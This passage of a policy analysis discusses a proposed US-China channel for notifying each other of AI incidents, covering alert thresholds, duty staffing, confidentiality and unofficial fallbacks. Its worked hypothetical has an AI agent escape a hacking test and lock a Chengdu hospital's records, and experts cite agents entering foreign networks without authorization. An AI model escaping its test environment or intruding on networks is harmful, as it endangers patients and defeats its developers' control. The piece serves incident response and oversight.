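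The next test came within a week, when the US announced rules on November 16 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers abroad. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump and Xi still met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, and both Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* and the Chinese accounts indicate that AI came up. The Straits Times reports that Beijing, in its account of the meeting, called for more coordination on AI safety without mentioning the chip rules.

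The results of the meeting remain vague. Nobody has said what Trump's "joint guardrails" would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called only for AI to remain under human control. Bessent reported a promise to keep humans involved in major military actions, which goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

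The leaders' meeting was separate from the November round of the dialogue, which specialists and senior officials were supposed to attend. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed November 27 for the round and were settling the agenda and participants. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the date. On November 24, after the summit, a comment article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the round as due that month.

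As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, so it is not publicly known whether it did, who attended, or whether anyone agreed to anything. Trade officials were more open about their own work. A farm working group under the Board of Trade met on November 23 and 24, and China's commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*.

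If neither side says anything about a planned AI meeting, it may have been postponed, or both sides may have wanted it kept quiet. Outsiders cannot tell which, and that is a good reason to disclose whether the specialists met and keep only what they say confidential.

### Thresholds and staffing

The incident channel is also mostly undefined. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

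Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has given VOA the fullest public outline of such a channel. He thinks a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorization. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions. He thinks it could stay useful when tensions rise, but only if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

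Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold. He thinks the governments would focus on incidents that injure people or do major economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close.

The two thresholds would produce very different numbers of notices. If agents from the two countries broke into each other's networks 200 times a year, and one break-in in 50 caused serious harm (both figures are invented), Triolo's trigger would produce about four notices a week and Chan's about four a year. Staff who handle four notices a week would know the procedure well but might stop reading them carefully. Four a year would get everyone's attention, but each would arrive after the damage. One solution would be to send minor notices in a weekly batch and serious ones immediately.

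Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful for an investigation but hard to apply in the first few hours, when nobody may know whether an AI agent escaped or a criminal sent it. An alert form should therefore let the sender mark the cause as unknown. Sisson also thinks that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders, which is a sensible exception to leaving the channel to technical staff.

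The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the US and Russia have run since 1988, could be a model for staffing the exchange. Duty officers work there at all hours and send each other notices in agreed formats. Most of each message is already written, so an officer does not have to compose a diplomatic letter in the middle of the night. In 2013 the two governments decided to use the same link for questions about cyber incidents.

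### An alert about a hospital

In Chan's hypothetical example, an American developer's agent escapes from a hacking test and gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu.

| Hours | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent locks the hospital's patient records. Doctors switch to paper and ambulances go elsewhere. |
| 1 | The hospital tells the Chinese authorities that somebody has attacked it. |
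| 2 | The developer's monitoring program flags strange traffic, and an engineer stops the agent. |
| 4 | The developer traces the traffic to the hospital and calls the American duty desk. |
| 5 | The duty officer checks the threshold and sends the alert. |
| 5¼ | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt without commenting on the cause. |
| 6 | Chinese technicians compare the alert with the hospital's logs and begin to unlock the records. |
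| 10 | China replies that the records are coming back, but that the logs show a second address not listed in the alert. It asks whether this is the same agent. |
| 12 | The developer finds that it is, and the US sends the agent's activity at that address. |
| 72 | The US sends a fuller report on an agreed template. |

The alert at hour 5 should contain whatever the hospital needs to recover, including the time of the break-in, the internet addresses involved, the machines the agent touched, any passwords it took, instructions for undoing the damage, and confirmation that someone has stopped the agent. It should also give a time for the next message. The American side can leave out the developer's name, the model, the test it escaped from, and how the developer noticed, because the Chinese technicians do not need those details.

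The alert cannot prove that the break-in was an accident, but a real attacker would be reluctant to list every machine and password, because the list helps the hospital shut the sender out for good. The second address in the logs would alarm the Chinese side, since it could mean that the Americans had kept a way in, so a quick answer at hour 12 matters almost as much as the original alert.

A slow approval process could ruin this timetable. If four officials each had to approve the alert and each took two hours, it would leave at hour 12 or 13, after the Chinese government had spent half a day investigating what looked like an American attack. The duty officer should be able to send a standard alert without prior approval and inform the ministers afterwards. The timetable also depends on the developer calling the duty desk at hour 4, which no US federal law requires.

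The Chinese side might well discover the agent first, so the channel needs to carry questions as well as alerts. For example, the Chinese side could send a list of addresses and ask whether they belong to an American developer. The American duty officer could then answer "yes", "no" or "still checking" within a fixed time. "Still checking" has to be an acceptable answer because a "no" that later turned out to be false would do lasting damage.

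Suppose the US had announced new chip restrictions the day before. A Chinese spokesperson would be tempted to present the alert as a confession, and an American one might accuse China of exaggerating the damage. An agreement to keep the messages confidential would stop both from quoting them, but the hospital's patients should still learn what had happened to them. The governments could also agree that an alert is not an admission of legal liability, while leaving the hospital free to sue the developer on other evidence.

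### Leaders, secrecy and the Treasury

A serious argument against separating an exchange from politics is that such channels usually open because leaders want them. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during President Nixon's summit in Moscow, and the US-China military talks resumed after Biden and Xi agreed to them. In 2026 an AI channel became possible partly because Trump was willing. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such discussions, The Straits Times reports. Without political support, specialists might not be allowed to meet, however well their remit is written.

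This is a good argument for how to start a channel, but a weaker one for how to run it. The 1972 agreement began with a summit, and the navies then ran it. The AI channel still depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both of them were in charge, which gives little assurance about what will happen under their successors. In the same report on the Shenzhen meeting, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents do not have to step into every dispute.

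The second objection is that secrecy invites scandal. Politicians who discover a hidden exchange with a rival will suspect the worst, and those involved will struggle to defend themselves without revealing secrets, much as happened in 1999. The risk was clear again in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Bessent said the matter did not come up in Shenzhen, and the summit went ahead. An AI specialist with regular private contacts in Beijing would have far less protection than a company that both governments want to deal with.

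Governments can reduce this risk without publishing the messages. They could publish the exchange's remit, its meeting dates and the names of the two offices in charge, and let a few legislators from both parties read the records. US law already requires the executive branch to send Congress the text of international agreements, and allows it to send secret ones only to certain committees. Telling legislators early also lets them object to the exchange before much depends on it. Some will leak information, but the exchange is much more likely to survive a leak if Congress already knew about it.

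The third objection is specific to the 2026 arrangement and is the hardest to answer. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the same people run both. According to Mint, Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rules of November 16. The Treasury was therefore preparing an AI safety meeting with China while working on new restrictions on Chinese AI companies. The trade truce also expires on January 10, 2027, and if it is not renewed, the AI dialogue could easily end with it.

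The arrangement is practical because Bessent and He meet often, their staffs know each other, and a new body would have taken months to set up. The chip rules also did not stop the leaders from discussing AI three days later, so the two subjects were not completely linked. But one mild quarrel is a weak test, especially when both leaders wanted a friendly summit that week and China had not yet carried out its threat of countermeasures. Taiwan would be a more severe test. A dispute over it led China to cancel talks in 2022, and Xi warned in Shenzhen that the US should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

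The governments could leave the broad dialogue with the Treasury but move the incident channel elsewhere. In the US it could go to CAISI, the office that already tests models, or to an agency that handles cyberattacks. In China it could go to the national computer emergency response team, which already deals with foreign counterparts about attacks. None of these bodies negotiates tariffs. They would still take orders from their governments, but a minister who wanted to stop the alerts would have to give a separate order and could not use a cancelled trade meeting as an excuse.

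### Unofficial talks as a fallback

If governments stop talking, the unofficial experts in Track II dialogues may be able to continue. Their meetings are easier to sustain because nobody has to treat them as a concession. The talks between Tsinghua and Brookings, for example, continued after the 2022 suspension.

Track II groups can also finish work that officials have left undone. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, a decade after the weapons laboratories failed to complete their own. An AI group could write a similar glossary for incident notices. It could also rehearse an alert like the one from the hospital, with retired officials acting as the duty officers, and send both governments a list of what they needed to know that was missing from the form.

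However, unofficial experts cannot replace the incident channel. They usually learn of an accident from the news, and a developer would not tell a professor in another country which hospital's systems its agent had entered. They are also not fully independent of their governments. Many Chinese participants work for state institutions, and American ones may need government funding or approval to travel, so a government that is angry enough can stop these meetings as well.

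Unofficial contacts are most useful if officials prepare for a suspension of the official exchange. Each government could name two or three people outside government whom the other side's specialists already know, and both could agree that these people may carry a message when the official line goes unanswered. A message passed this way would be slower and carry less authority than an alert from a duty desk, but it might have helped in February 2023, when China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.
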